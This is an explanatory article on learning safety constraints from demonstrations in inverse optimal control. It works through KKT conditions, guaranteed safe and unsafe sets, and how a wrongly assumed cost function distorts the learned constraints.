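# Learning constraints from demonstrations when the cost function is uncertain

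## Inferring costs and constraints from observed behaviour

Ordinary optimal control starts with a cost, such as fuel or travel time, and constraints, such as a speed limit or a wall, and computes the best course of action. Inverse optimal control starts with a recorded course of action, called a demonstration, and infers the cost that the demonstrator was minimising, the constraints it was obeying, or both. The demonstrator may be a person or another machine. Engineers use these methods to teach robots by demonstration. Economists similarly try to infer shoppers' preferences from their purchases.

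Costs and constraints can produce the same behaviour. A driver who stays a metre from the kerb may find being closer unpleasant (a cost) or may follow a rule never to come closer (a constraint). Most methods for learning constraints avoid this ambiguity by assuming that the demonstrator's cost function is known exactly. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) points out that it rarely is. It is harder to determine how much can be learned about the constraints when the cost function is known only roughly or not at all, and doing so first requires some formal tools.

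### The forward problem

The problem that the demonstrator solves is the forward problem. Write z for the whole demonstration: the states x₀, x₁, … that the system passes through (a car's position and speed, say) and the controls u₀, u₁, … that the demonstrator applies (steering, throttle). The demonstrator chooses z to

minimise c(z)

subject to gᵢ(z) ≤ 0 for every inequality constraint i, and hⱼ(z) = 0 for every equality constraint j.

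The function c is the cost. The equality constraints specify the required start and goal, along with the dynamics, xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ), which determine the next state from the current state and control. The inequality constraints specify the safety limits, which the demonstrator may not violate, however much doing so would reduce the cost. Each gᵢ is zero or negative where the demonstrator may go and positive where it may not, so learning a constraint means learning the boundary between a safe set and an unsafe set.

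An arbitrary unknown function would be hopeless to recover from a handful of demonstrations. Researchers therefore usually write the cost as a weighted sum of known terms,

c(z) = w₁φ₁(z) + w₂φ₂(z) + … ,

where a term φ might be squared acceleration or distance from a target. The terms are given and the cost weights w₁, w₂, … are the unknowns. Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger (2025), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation*, describe this design as fairly standard. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, because doubling all of them doubles the cost of every trajectory and leaves the cheapest one where it was.

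Reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error, treats the same problem as maximising a reward r. The cost is minus the reward, so cost weights become reward weights. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026), for example, writes the total cost as the sum of −r(xₜ, uₜ) over time. The usual setting is a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends on the current state and action, possibly with some randomness. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called a policy.

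The two fields use "cost" differently. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), like much of that literature, uses it for the accumulated harm that a constraint caps, so a "cost function" there belongs with the constraints gᵢ and not with c. The survey also separates hard constraints, which hold the harm to its minimum on every trajectory, from soft constraints, which cap only its expected value and so permit an occasional bad trajectory if others make up for it.

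### The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions

A demonstration is locally optimal if no permitted trajectory close to it has a lower cost. The four Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions express this property as equations and inequalities that a learner can use. They assign each constraint a number called a Lagrange multiplier, written λᵢ for an inequality and νⱼ for an equality.

1. Primal feasibility: gᵢ(z) ≤ 0 and hⱼ(z) = 0. The demonstration obeys every constraint.
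2. Non-negative multipliers: λᵢ ≥ 0. An inequality constraint can push a trajectory back into the permitted region and never out of it. The νⱼ may take either sign, since an equality holds the trajectory from both sides.
3. Complementary slackness: λᵢgᵢ(z) = 0. Either the demonstration touches the constraint, which is then active, or the constraint is slack and its multiplier is zero.
4. Stationarity: ∇c(z) + Σλᵢ∇gᵢ(z) + Σνⱼ∇hⱼ(z) = 0. The gradient ∇ of a function points in the direction in which the function rises fastest. If the demonstrator could still lower its cost by moving in some direction, then a constraint must block that direction, and the push of the constraints exactly cancels the pull of the cost.

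The multiplier measures how strongly a constraint affects the best achievable cost. It is the rate at which that cost would fall if the limit were relaxed slightly.

The conditions are guaranteed to hold at a local optimum only under a regularity assumption, or constraint qualification, which excludes degenerate cases where the constraint gradients do not correctly describe the permitted region. When the cost and constraints are convex, every local optimum is also global, and the conditions are also sufficient. Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd's *Imputing a Convex Objective Function* (2011) works in this setting. The problem is seldom convex for a robot arm or a quadrotor, so the conditions are only necessary, and a trajectory can satisfy all four without being globally or even locally optimal.

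### A worked example with two numbers

A very small case shows the conditions at work. A demonstrator picks two numbers, x and y, so as to minimise

w₁(x − 4)² + w₂(y − 2)².

There are no dynamics. The true weights are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, and the demonstrator must keep x + y ≤ 3. Without this constraint, it would choose (4, 2), where the cost is zero, but that point is not allowed because 4 + 2 = 6.

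Put g(x, y) = x + y − 3. Its gradient is (1, 1), so stationarity gives one equation for each number:

2(x − 4) + λ = 0

4(y − 2) + λ = 0.

λ must be positive, because λ = 0 would give the forbidden point (4, 2). Complementary slackness then requires x + y = 3. Substituting x = 4 − λ/2 and y = 2 − λ/4 from the two equations gives 6 − 3λ/4 = 3, so λ = 4, x = 2 and y = 1. The problem is convex, so (2, 1) is the global optimum, with a cost of 4 + 2 = 6. The demonstrator ends up two units from (4, 2) in x but only one in y because errors in y weigh twice as much.

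At (2, 1), the gradient of the cost is (−4, −4). The constraint's gradient, (1, 1), times its multiplier, 4, is (4, 4), so the two cancel. The multiplier also approximates how much the best cost falls per unit increase in the limit. Raising the limit from 3 to 3.1 lowers the best cost from 6 to about 5.61, a drop close to the 0.4 expected from a multiplier of 4.

The learner observes only the choice (2, 1). It has to infer the demonstrator's weights, the line x + y = 3 and the multiplier 4, except for any it is already given.

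A real learner has even less information than this, because sensors are noisy. If the recorded point is (1.99, 1), the sum is 2.99 and the constraint looks slack. Complementary slackness then sets the multiplier to zero, and the learner treats the constraint as having no influence. Rickenbach and colleagues observe that under Gaussian noise a recorded point lands exactly on a boundary with probability zero, so applying the conditions exactly discards every inequality constraint. Practical methods accept demonstrations that satisfy the conditions approximately and look for the explanation with the smallest errors.

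### Three inverse problems

The forward problem is to find z given the cost and the constraints, while in an inverse problem z is given. The multipliers are always unknown because they can't be observed, and what else is unknown depends on what the learner already knows.

When only the cost is unknown, the learner knows that x + y may not exceed 3 and looks for the weights w₁ and w₂. With z fixed, the stationarity condition is linear in the weights and multipliers, so Rickenbach and colleagues can write the search as a regression problem. This is classical inverse optimal control, and its counterpart for Markov decision processes is inverse reinforcement learning.

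When only the constraints are unknown, the learner knows the cost weights and searches for the constraint boundary. It usually assumes a shape for the constraint, such as a half-plane or a box, with adjustable parameters θ. This is harder than inferring the weights when the constraints are known. The stationarity condition multiplies the constraint's gradient, which may depend on θ, by the unknown multiplier λ, so the equation can contain products of unknowns. Complementary slackness also requires that, for every constraint at every moment, either the trajectory touches the boundary or the multiplier is zero.

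When both the cost and the constraint are unknown, the same equations have to determine the cost weights, constraint parameters and multipliers. Chou and colleagues formulated this joint problem in 2020, with separate unknown parameters for the cost and the constraint. Many combinations of these values can usually explain the same choice, and this ambiguity is the main obstacle to dropping the assumption of a known cost.

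### From Kalman to the KKT methods

Work on inferring costs came before work on inferring constraints. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) posed the inverse problem of optimal control, which is to find every cost for which a given control law is optimal, without presuming that there is only one. A control law is a rule that turns the current state into a control. Kalman analysed the problem completely for a narrow class of linear systems with constant coefficients, a single control variable and quadratic costs.

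In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied how to infer rewards from observed behaviour in Markov decision processes. They characterised the full set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal and found that it is large, a problem they called degeneracy. To choose among these rewards, they used a heuristic that prefers one that distinguishes the observed policy as much as possible from other policies, which linear programming can find.

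KKT methods arrived about a decade later. In 2011 Keshavarz and colleagues took the constraints as known, wrote the objective as a weighted sum of chosen functions, and searched for the weights and multipliers that minimized the errors in the KKT conditions. This search is a convex problem, so it is easy to solve. In a simulated test with 200 observations of demand for five products, the recovered utility function predicted demand on fresh data with a relative error of 6%. The method also had to rule out a constant objective, which fits any data because it makes every permitted choice optimal. One way to do this is to fix the weight of some part of the objective at 1.

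Johnson, Aghasadeghi and Bretl extended the idea to continuous-time systems in *Inverse optimal control for deterministic continuous-time nonlinear systems* (2013), using the conditions of the minimum principle in place of the KKT conditions. Their method needed only one differential equation and one least-squares fit, while the three earlier methods they compared it with had to solve a complete forward problem for each candidate cost. It required known dynamics and endpoints, and they left limits on states and inputs to future work.

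In *Inverse KKT* (2017), Englert, Vien and Toussaint inferred cost weights from demonstrations for robots that slid boxes, closed drawers and opened doors. The user supplies the constraints and a list of candidate cost terms, and a quadratic program returns the weights, scaled to sum to one. They modelled contact between hand and object as an equality constraint rather than a cost on distance, because minimising a cost does not guarantee that it reaches zero, and the hand could stop just short of the handle and fail to open the door.

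### Why constraints deserve separate treatment

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, argue that an autonomous car must avoid collisions outright, and that penalizing them in the cost function is not equivalent. Turning every limit into a penalty would allow costs to be learned as before, but the car could then cross a limit whenever doing so reduced its other costs by more than the penalty.

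Rickenbach and colleagues restate a known theorem that a penalty proportional to the constraint violation gives the same solution as the constraint itself if the penalty's weight is at least as large as the constraint's multiplier. In the two-number example, this threshold is 4. With a weight of 5 on each unit by which x + y exceeds 3, the demonstrator still chooses (2, 1), but with a weight of 2 it chooses (3, 1.5) and exceeds the limit by 1.5.

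So a learner that saw (2, 1) could explain it by a penalty of 5 and be exactly right about this task. But if the target for x moves from 4 to 8, the multiplier rises from 4 to about 9.3, and a penalty of 5 is no longer large enough to enforce the limit. A demonstrator with the real constraint still stops where x + y = 3, while one with the learned penalty settles on (5.5, 0.75), a total of 6.25, which is more than twice the limit.

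Liu and colleagues make the same point with routes on a map. A short route through a certain state earns a reward of 10, a longer route around it earns 9, and the expert always takes the longer one. A learner can conclude that the state is forbidden or that passing through it has a cost of, for example, 1.5. Either conclusion explains the expert's choice. In a new environment where the longer route earns only 8, a learner that drew the first conclusion still takes the longer route, while one that drew the second takes the short route for a net reward of 8.5.

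Neither example proves that the expert was following a constraint. If the expert was really responding to a penalty of 1.5, the second learner's inference is more accurate, and the first learner will keep making needless detours. Treating a limit as hard is an assumption about the demonstrator. The assumption is sensible for collisions and legal driving, where the limit does not depend on the task, and Chou and colleagues base their argument for reusing constraints on limits of this kind. Their example is the scene of a car accident, which a vehicle must avoid whatever its task. A constraint learned in one task can be reused in others, even though those tasks may need different cost functions.

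The older KKT methods took the constraints as given and learned the cost. In that 2018 paper, Chou and colleagues did the reverse, learning the constraints from a known cost. They fixed the cost because a learner that treats a constraint as one more penalty cannot determine whether a motion served to avoid the penalty, to lower the true cost, or both. If the cost is known, the learner can infer that any lower-cost motion the demonstrator could otherwise have taken must break some constraint.

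Work in reinforcement learning made the same choice. According to Liu and colleagues, its algorithms assume observable rewards because different combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues no longer required the learner to know the dynamics, but they still defined constrained inverse optimal control with a known reward and treated the unknown-reward case in an appendix.

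## Learning constraints when the cost is known

Chou and colleagues stated the known-cost assumption precisely in their 2018 paper. For each demonstration, the learner has the cost function c that the demonstrator minimised, including its weights, along with the dynamics, the control limits, and the required start and goal. The only unknown is a safety constraint that all the tasks share.

### Cheaper trajectories must be unsafe

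Suppose the demonstration is globally optimal, meaning that no permitted trajectory has a lower cost. Then any lower-cost trajectory that respects the dynamics, the control limits, the start and the goal must break the unknown constraint, because otherwise the demonstrator would have taken it.

In the two-number example, the demonstrator chose (2, 1), which has a cost of 6. The points (3, 1) and (2, 2) have lower costs, 3 and 4, so both must be forbidden, as must every other point with a cost below 6. These points fill an ellipse centred on (4, 2), with (2, 1) on its edge. The learner has found a region of unsafe choices without seeing anyone make one. But it learns nothing in this way about (0, 0), which has a cost of 24, because the demonstrator would have passed over that point whether or not it was allowed.

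A real trajectory passes through many states, so if a lower-cost trajectory is unsafe, we can infer only that at least one of its states is unsafe, not which one. The 2018 method of Chou and colleagues handles this ambiguity in two stages.

The first stage uses hit-and-run sampling to collect trajectories that have lower cost than the demonstration and obey the known constraints. Starting from one such trajectory, the sampler repeatedly picks a random direction and moves a random distance along it without leaving the set of such trajectories. In the long run, the samples cover this set evenly.

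The second stage divides the space into cells and labels each one 0 for safe or 1 for unsafe. Every cell that a demonstration visits must be 0, and every cheaper trajectory must pass through at least one cell labelled 1. Finding labels that meet these conditions is an integer program, for which standard solvers exist. Many labellings may meet the conditions, so to check whether a cell is certainly unsafe, the method labels it safe and runs the solver again. If no solution remains, the cell is unsafe in every labelling that fits the data.

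Lower-cost trajectories are most informative when they differ from the demonstration at a single state. All the other states are known to be safe, so the changed state must be unsafe. The method therefore also samples short segments while keeping the rest of the demonstration fixed. This is valid if the cost adds up over time, because lowering the cost of a segment then lowers the cost of the whole trajectory.

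In a small test on a grid of 25 cells, there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible unsafe sets. Four demonstrations of shortest paths around a U-shaped obstacle reduce this to 256 if the learner uses only the fact that the visited cells are safe, and to three if it also uses the lower-cost trajectories. No further demonstration can distinguish those three, because every lower-cost trajectory that enters one of the two doubtful cells also enters the other. The learner knows that at least one of these cells is unsafe but can't tell which.

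If the system moves at most a distance Δx in one time step, the learner can prove that a state is unsafe only if the state lies within Δx of an obstacle's edge. To identify which state on a lower-cost trajectory is unsafe, the state's neighbours must already be known to be safe, so the unsafe state can be at most one step from a safe one. In continuous time, only states on the edge can be proven unsafe. Learning about the interior requires an assumption about the obstacle's shape.

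The demonstrator need not be perfect if the learner can bound the demonstrator's error. If a demonstration costs at most a fraction δ more than the optimum, the learner can keep only the trajectories that cost less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ. These are still certainly unsafe, but there may be few of them if δ is large. For people steering a simulated car around an obstacle, Chou and colleagues treated trajectories below 90% of the demonstrated cost as certainly unsafe. Between 90% and 100%, they assigned a probability of being unsafe that fell steadily to zero. The learned map had larger errors than in any of their other experiments, as they had expected, because some of the labels were probably wrong.

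### What the cost gradient reveals at a local optimum

It is hard for a person to give a globally optimal demonstration, and hard to sample lower-cost trajectories for a complicated machine. In 2020, Chou and colleagues replaced the global optimality assumption and the sampling with the KKT conditions, which require only that the demonstration be locally optimal. They first developed the method for a known cost function.

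Return to the choice (2, 1), with the weights known to be 1 and 2. The learner assumes that the constraint is a half-plane, a₁x + a₂y ≤ b, and has to find a₁, a₂ and b. Stationarity at (2, 1) requires

(−4, −4) + λ(a₁, a₂) = (0, 0).

The cost gradient isn't zero, so λ can't be zero either. Since λ must be positive, (a₁, a₂) has to be a positive multiple of (1, 1). By complementary slackness, the boundary must pass through (2, 1). With (a₁, a₂) = (1, 1), this gives b = 2 + 1 = 3, and the learner has recovered

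x + y ≤ 3.

The multiplier is still undetermined, but its value doesn't affect which half-plane is recovered. Writing the constraint as 2x + 2y ≤ 6 would halve λ from 4 to 2 and describe the same half-plane. The weights set the direction of the cost gradient, so with any other ratio between them, the same steps would return a line with a different slope.

The cheaper-trajectory argument gives the same answer here. The half-plane must include (2, 1) and exclude the whole ellipse of cheaper points. The only line that separates the two is the tangent to the ellipse at (2, 1), x + y = 3.

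For full trajectories, the learner searches for constraint parameters θ and multipliers λ that satisfy the KKT conditions of every demonstration. Binary variables record whether each state touches the boundary. If θ only shifts the sides of a shape, as with a box whose faces keep their orientation, the search is a mixed-integer linear program, which solvers can handle exactly. If θ can also tilt or bend the boundary, the conditions contain products of θ and λ. Chou and colleagues then solve a relaxed version of the problem, which can still classify individual states as safe or unsafe but doesn't return θ.

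### Guaranteed safe and guaranteed unsafe sets

Usually more than one θ fits the demonstrations. Let F be the set of values of θ for which suitable multipliers exist. The guaranteed safe set contains the states that are safe under every θ in F, and the guaranteed unsafe set contains the states that are unsafe under every θ in F. The learner can't classify states that are safe under some θ in F and unsafe under others.

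The method can use these definitions without listing F. To classify a state p, it requires p to be unsafe and looks for any θ that still explains the demonstrations. If there is none, p is guaranteed safe. Requiring p to be safe instead tests whether p is guaranteed unsafe. A planner can run the safety test on each state of a proposed route and accept the route only if every state passes. In one simulation, a robot arm had to keep a heavy object away from some glassware inside an elliptical zone, and each test took 0.07 seconds on average.

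These sets are conservative, meaning the guaranteed safe set contains no unsafe states and the guaranteed unsafe set contains no safe ones. In the proof by Chou and colleagues, θ* is the true constraint parameter.

1. Each demonstration is a local optimum under the true cost and the true constraint, so it satisfies the KKT conditions with θ*. Therefore θ* belongs to F.
2. Take any state p in the guaranteed safe set. Every member of F marks p safe, and θ* is a member, so θ* marks p safe.
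3. θ* describes the real constraint, so p really is safe. The same argument works for the guaranteed unsafe set.

Everything depends on θ* being in F, and three premises put it there.

- **The cost is exact.** Stationarity has to hold for the true constraint when the learner inserts its own version of the cost gradient. If the weights are wrong, θ* may fail that test and drop out of F.
- **The constraint family is correct.** If the obstacle is round and the learner considers only half-planes, no θ* exists. The learner may not know how many simple shapes make up the obstacle, so Chou and colleagues start with one box and add more until some arrangement explains the demonstrations. This gives only a lower bound on the number of boxes, and the guarantee can fail if the true number is higher.
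- **The demonstrations are exact local optima.** If the learner has to tolerate errors in the KKT conditions, the guarantee lapses, because there is no general rule that connects how much a trajectory overspends with how badly it violates the conditions.

The method can still do well without the guarantee. Chou and colleagues used virtual reality to record five human demonstrations of a seven-jointed robot bartender delivering drinks. The arm had to keep the glass level, avoid the furniture and stay out of the customer's personal space. The assumed cost was the length of the path measured in joint angles. From these imperfect demonstrations, the method fitted 15 unknown parameters in 17 seconds, and the sets it labeled guaranteed safe and guaranteed unsafe matched the true ones. The older approach of sampling lower-cost trajectories failed to identify the bar top and cabinet as unsafe, because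 the arm's bulk multiplied the number of constraints to check and that approach could process too few samples.

However, even a single recovered limit can be inaccurate. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues used one expert trajectory per task to recover one number in the constraint for each of four simulated robots. For a quadcopter avoiding a sphere, they recovered the squared radius of 64 exactly. For a two-legged "half-cheetah" that had to stay ahead of position −3, they got −2.98. But for a four-legged "ant" with the same limit, they got −2.05, almost one unit too strict. The ant's demonstrations also had larger errors in the KKT conditions.

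### Why local optimality teaches less than global optimality

The learner draws a different conclusion from the choice (2, 1) if it assumes that the unsafe set is a disc instead of a half-plane. Stationarity still gives the direction (1, 1), so the disc must touch (2, 1) and have its centre up and to the right, but it can have any radius. Every such disc lies in the region x + y > 3, so the guaranteed safe set is again x + y ≤ 3. But because the disc can be arbitrarily small, no point lies in every such disc, and the guaranteed unsafe set is empty.

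Under global optimality, the disc must also cover every point with a lower cost. The smallest such disc is centred at (4, 3) with a radius of about 2.8. Every larger candidate contains it, so everything inside the smallest disc is guaranteed to be unsafe.

Part of this gap arises because the KKT conditions depend on slopes but not curvature, so a point can satisfy them without being a local optimum. If the disc's radius were less than about 1.9, the demonstrator could lower its cost by sliding around the edge, so (2, 1) wouldn't be a local optimum, but it would still satisfy the KKT conditions.

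In an example from Chou and colleagues, a point robot travels around a rectangular obstacle, and the learner is told that the obstacle is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Sampling lower-cost trajectories shows that a sizeable part of the box must be unsafe. If the learner assumes only local optimality, a horizontal line of zero thickness that the middle of each path rests on explains the demonstrations as well as the real obstacle does, because no small change to a path lowers its cost. The learner then can't guarantee that any area is safe or unsafe. Better-placed demonstrations can let it recover the obstacle even under this weaker assumption. In a second example, explaining the paths would take two separate lines, but the learner is told that there is only one box, so it recovers the whole obstacle.

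A theorem in the same paper generalizes this. Every global optimum is also a local one, so assuming global optimality rules out at least as many values of θ. At least as many states then get the same label from all the remaining values. Any state that can be proved unsafe from locally optimal demonstrations can therefore also be proved unsafe from globally optimal ones.

However, the theorem assumes that the learner has every lower-cost trajectory, and real samplers miss most of them when the dynamics are complicated. Assuming that demonstrations are globally optimal is also riskier than assuming they are locally optimal. For example, a driver who doesn't know about a short cut may take the best version of the longer route. A learner that assumes this route is globally optimal will infer that something blocks the short cut and mark a safe road as unsafe. It would infer nothing about the short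 cut if it assumed only local optimality.

### Ranking the possible constraints by likelihood

The guaranteed sets don't indicate which of the remaining constraints is the most plausible. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank them by probability. They take the reward as given and assume a noisy expert, who follows a trajectory ξ with probability

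P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z,

where R(ξ) is its total reward and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all permitted trajectories. Better trajectories are more likely, but the expert sometimes takes a worse one.

Adding a constraint removes some trajectories, which makes Z smaller and the remaining trajectories more likely. The best explanation is therefore the constraint that removes the most probability without removing any demonstration. This reasoning is a softer form of the argument from lower-cost trajectories, in which a missing trajectory counts as evidence in proportion to how likely it would have been without the constraint.

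In the earlier example of two routes, the short one has a reward of 10 and the longer one a reward of 9. With no constraint, a noisy expert takes the longer route about 27% of the time, and the chance of five such trips in a row is about 0.14%. If the short route is forbidden, the expert always takes the longer one, so five such trips are strong evidence for a constraint. Unlike in the earlier methods, the scale of the reward matters. Doubling both rewards would cut the 27% to 12% and make each trip on the longer route stronger evidence. The learner therefore has to know both the reward and how closely the expert pursues it.

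Without restrictions, this criterion would always forbid everything the expert didn't do. Scobee and Sastry avoid that by adding one simple constraint at a time, on a single state, action or feature of the environment, and stopping when the next one barely improves the match between predicted and observed behaviour. In a simulated grid world they recovered most of the true constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal lay to the right, so an expert would hardly ever have made that move even if it were allowed, and its absence was weak evidence of a ban. The method also needs clean data, since a single demonstration that crosses a limit rules that limit out.

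In their test with people, they learned the reward from people walking across an empty floor instead of writing it by hand. They then put an obstacle in the way, recorded 16 volunteers walking around it, and inferred the constraint while keeping the reward fixed. The method found the obstacle in the middle of the floor, but it missed some of the cells the obstacle covered and marked three cells that were free.

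### Choosing demonstrations that press against the constraint

The methods described so far need either a grid or a known family of shapes. Chou, Wang and Berenson (2021), in *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, loosened that requirement by using the cost gradient differently. They train a Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown function that gives a best estimate and a measure of uncertainty at every point, using two kinds of information extracted from each demonstration.

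The first is where the demonstration touches the constraint. For each moment, the learner tries to satisfy stationarity with the unknown constraint's multiplier set to zero. If that is impossible, the unknown constraint must be active, so the state lies on its boundary. In the two-number example, no known constraint can cancel the gradient (−4, −4), so (2, 1) must be a boundary point. This check can miss some boundary states, but every state it identifies is on the boundary.

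The second is the direction of the constraint's gradient at each boundary state. The learner sets the multiplier of each boundary state to 1 and solves the equation for the gradient. Under mild conditions, the result has the right direction, but the true gradient's length remains unknown. The Gaussian process then fits a function that is zero at the boundary states and has gradients in the recovered directions.

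A demonstration that never touches the constraint provides neither kind of information. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, therefore let the learner choose where the next demonstrations should start and end. The learner samples several plausible boundaries from the Gaussian process and finds the most uncertain point on each. It then looks for start and goal states close to that point on either side, so that the demonstrator is likely to touch the obstacle near it. The learner again relies on the known cost here. The demonstrator minimises the sum of its squared steps, which favours short, smooth paths, so the learner can predict that the demonstrator will pass as close to the obstacle as possible.

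For a simulated quadcopter and an hourglass-shaped obstacle, the resulting model classified 99.2% of 27,000 test points correctly, compared with 94.2% for a model learned from demonstrations with random starts and goals. With a simpler wheeled vehicle and three different obstacles, the improvement ranged from about one percentage point to almost five, and most of the errors avoided were near the obstacles' edges. Qiu and colleagues generated all of these demonstrations by minimising the same cost that they gave to the learner, so the results show the benefit of better placement when the cost is known but do not test that assumption.

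### Counterfactual KKT

In the main part of their 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues assume neither known dynamics nor a known family of shapes for the constraint. Their method, Counterfactual KKT, represents the constraint with a neural network and combines the two arguments from a known cost: the gradient at the demonstration and the better alternatives that the expert didn't take.

The method first trains a model of the dynamics on the expert's movements. It then takes short stretches of expert behaviour (24 steps by default) and adds random changes to the controls. The model predicts where each altered sequence would lead, so nobody has to carry it out. If the predicted total reward is higher than the expert's, the method treats the altered sequence as an example of unsafe behaviour.

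A short sequence can look good because its bad consequences come later, as when a robot gains speed just before it falls over. The comparison therefore includes the value of the final state, which is the highest reward obtainable from there without breaking the constraint. If no permitted continuation exists, this value is minus infinity. With this definition, Zhang and colleagues prove that any alternative sequence that scores strictly higher than the expert's must break the constraint somewhere within that sequence.

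Suppose, for contradiction, that the alternative scores higher and stays within the constraint throughout the stretch. Its final state must have a permitted continuation, or its score would be minus infinity. Joining the alternative to the best such continuation gives a permitted trajectory that starts from one of the expert's states and scores higher than the expert did from there. This contradicts the expert's global optimality.

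The lemma assumes global optimality, the true dynamics and the exact value of the final state, but the working method uses learned estimates of the last two. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked the selected alternatives against the true constraints in five simulated walking and running tasks, and found that between 92% and 100% of the alternatives contained a violation. In two of the tasks, the controls affect a joint angle or a position only after a delay, so violations were rare or absent on the first step and common by the last. Looking only one step ahead would have missed most of these violations.

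The method also approximates the KKT conditions. The exact conditions link each step of a trajectory to the next, and training on them was unstable, so the method applies a simplified version to each step separately.

Removing parts of the method shows why it needs both kinds of evidence. The networks were tested on movements from weaker policies, of which the true constraints permitted between 26% and 77%. Trained only on the better alternatives, the network ranked these movements well from safe to unsafe but rejected all of them. Trained with only the KKT terms, it was too permissive in four of the five tasks, and in four it ranked unfamiliar states barely better than chance, or worse. The alternatives supply examples of unsafe behaviour away from the demonstrations, while the expert data help put the boundary in a sensible place.

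Zhang and colleagues mainly compare Counterfactual KKT with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from recorded data but needs additional recordings that may include violations. In four simulated mazes, they measured the overlap between the learned and true unsafe regions, where 1 is a perfect match. Counterfactual KKT averaged 0.71 and ICSDICE 0.43. A planner using Counterfactual KKT's maps spent 4% to 9% of its time in truly unsafe regions, compared with 14% to 21% using ICSDICE's maps.

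In the five walking and running tasks, violations fell by between 35% and 97%. The largest drop was for an ant with a speed limit, from 87.5 violating steps per 1,000 to 2.8. The smallest was for the half-cheetah, which still averaged 54 per 1,000. The reward rose in two tasks and fell in the other three. The drops in violations are large, but a neural network fitted this way provides nothing equivalent to the guaranteed safe set.

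### When it is reasonable to treat the cost as known

The assumption that the cost is known is easiest to defend when the task has one obvious aim. A delivery robot crossing a warehouse should take a short path, and a courier should save time. Scobee and Sastry suggest generic rewards such as least time or least energy. If the demonstrator is a planning program, its cost is written in its code. If the same people can perform the task somewhere without the unknown constraint, the learner can first estimate their cost there, as in the walking experiment. This works only if their cost stays the same when the constraint is present.

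When the cost is known, a few safe demonstrations can be enough to establish that some unvisited places are dangerous. This conclusion can be proved if the demonstrations are exact local optima and the constraint family is correct.

Most of the supporting experiments, however, use simulated demonstrators that minimise exactly the cost given to the learner. Tests with human demonstrators are more informative about whether the assumption holds in practice, and their results are mostly encouraging. A simple path-length cost was good enough to learn the bartender's constraints, and a reward learned on an empty floor was good enough to locate an obstacle. But people in those tasks had little reason to do anything except move efficiently. A driver who also cares about comfort, fuel and the view has a cost with several terms, whose weights can't be determined from the task description.

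A learner that knows the cost exactly may still learn little about a constraint. Chou and colleagues found that path length, one of the most common costs in motion planning, leaves large gaps in what can be learned. When a demonstrator travels in a straight line alongside a wall, no shorter path exists from which the learner could infer the wall. In their experiment with a U-shaped obstacle, the guaranteed unsafe set never included the parts of the obstacle next to its long straight edges.

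## What happens to the constraints when the assumed cost is wrong

When a demonstrator's cost has several terms, an engineer usually picks the weights, often following convention. Qiu and colleagues, for example, note that costs like their sum of squared steps are common in research on learning constraints. Chou and colleagues concede that a "known" cost may rest on inaccurate prior knowledge.

An engineer who is unsure of the cost function's weights can consider a range of them, called a cost uncertainty set, and accept only the conclusions that hold for all weights in the range. If the range includes the true weights, the learner concludes less than it would with the exact cost, but its conclusions are still correct. The engineer can instead pick one set of weights and treat it as exact. If those weights are wrong, the cost is misspecified, and the learner draws as many conclusions as it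 would with the exact cost, but some of them are false.

### The two-number example with equal weights

The demonstrator in the two-number example chose (2, 1). Its true weights are 1 and 2, but suppose the learner assumes w = (1, 1). The cost gradient at (2, 1) is then (−4, −2) instead of (−4, −4), and stationarity requires

(−4, −2) + λ(a₁, a₂) = (0, 0).

So (a₁, a₂) must be a positive multiple of (2, 1). The boundary still has to pass through the demonstrator's choice, which gives

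2x + y ≤ 5

where the true constraint is x + y ≤ 3.

The learner now makes mistakes in both directions. The point (1, 2.5) is unsafe because x + y is 3.5, but the learner classifies it as safe because 2x + y is only 4.5. The point (3, −0.5) is safe because x + y is 2.5, but the learner classifies it as unsafe because 2x + y is 5.5. A robot that reuses the learned constraint in a new task with a target of (0, 4) will go straight there and exceed the true limit by 1.

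This error does not show up in the calculation. The KKT conditions hold exactly, with a multiplier of 2, and only one half-plane satisfies them. The learner therefore places every point in either the guaranteed safe set or the guaranteed unsafe set.

The proof that these sets are conservative assumes an exact cost, which the learner does not have here. For the true constraint, x + y ≤ 3, stationarity now requires −4 + λ = 0 and −2 + λ = 0, so λ would have to be both 4 and 2. The true constraint is therefore not in F, and the sets are no longer guaranteed to be conservative. The exact-cost assumption is easy to overlook because the theorem of Chou and colleagues lists only the constraint family as something the learner must know exactly.

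The size of the error depends on the ratio of the weights. If the learner assumes that the second weight is r times the first, it infers 2x + ry ≤ 4 + r. A wrong ratio rotates the boundary around (2, 1), so the error is zero at the demonstration and grows with distance from it. With r = 1, the learned boundary moves away from the true boundary by 1 unit for every 3 units along the true boundary. With r = 1.8, it moves away by 1 unit for every 19.

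If the learner had allowed for every ratio between 1 and 2, it would have left both (1, 2.5) and (3, −0.5) unclassified, because each is safe for some ratios in that range and unsafe for others.

The method based on lower-cost trajectories makes different errors. With equal weights, the points that seem to have a lower cost than (2, 1) fill a circle around (4, 2), and a thin slice of this circle extends into the safe region. The learner would label (2.5, 0.4) unsafe, for example, although its coordinates sum to 2.9. If the learner assumes no shape for the constraint, it labels a point safe only when a demonstrator has been there, regardless of the cost, so the wrong weights only make it too cautious. It labels unsafe points safe once it assumes a shape, such as a half-plane, and extends the boundary into places that no demonstrator visited.

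### Can more demonstrations expose the error?

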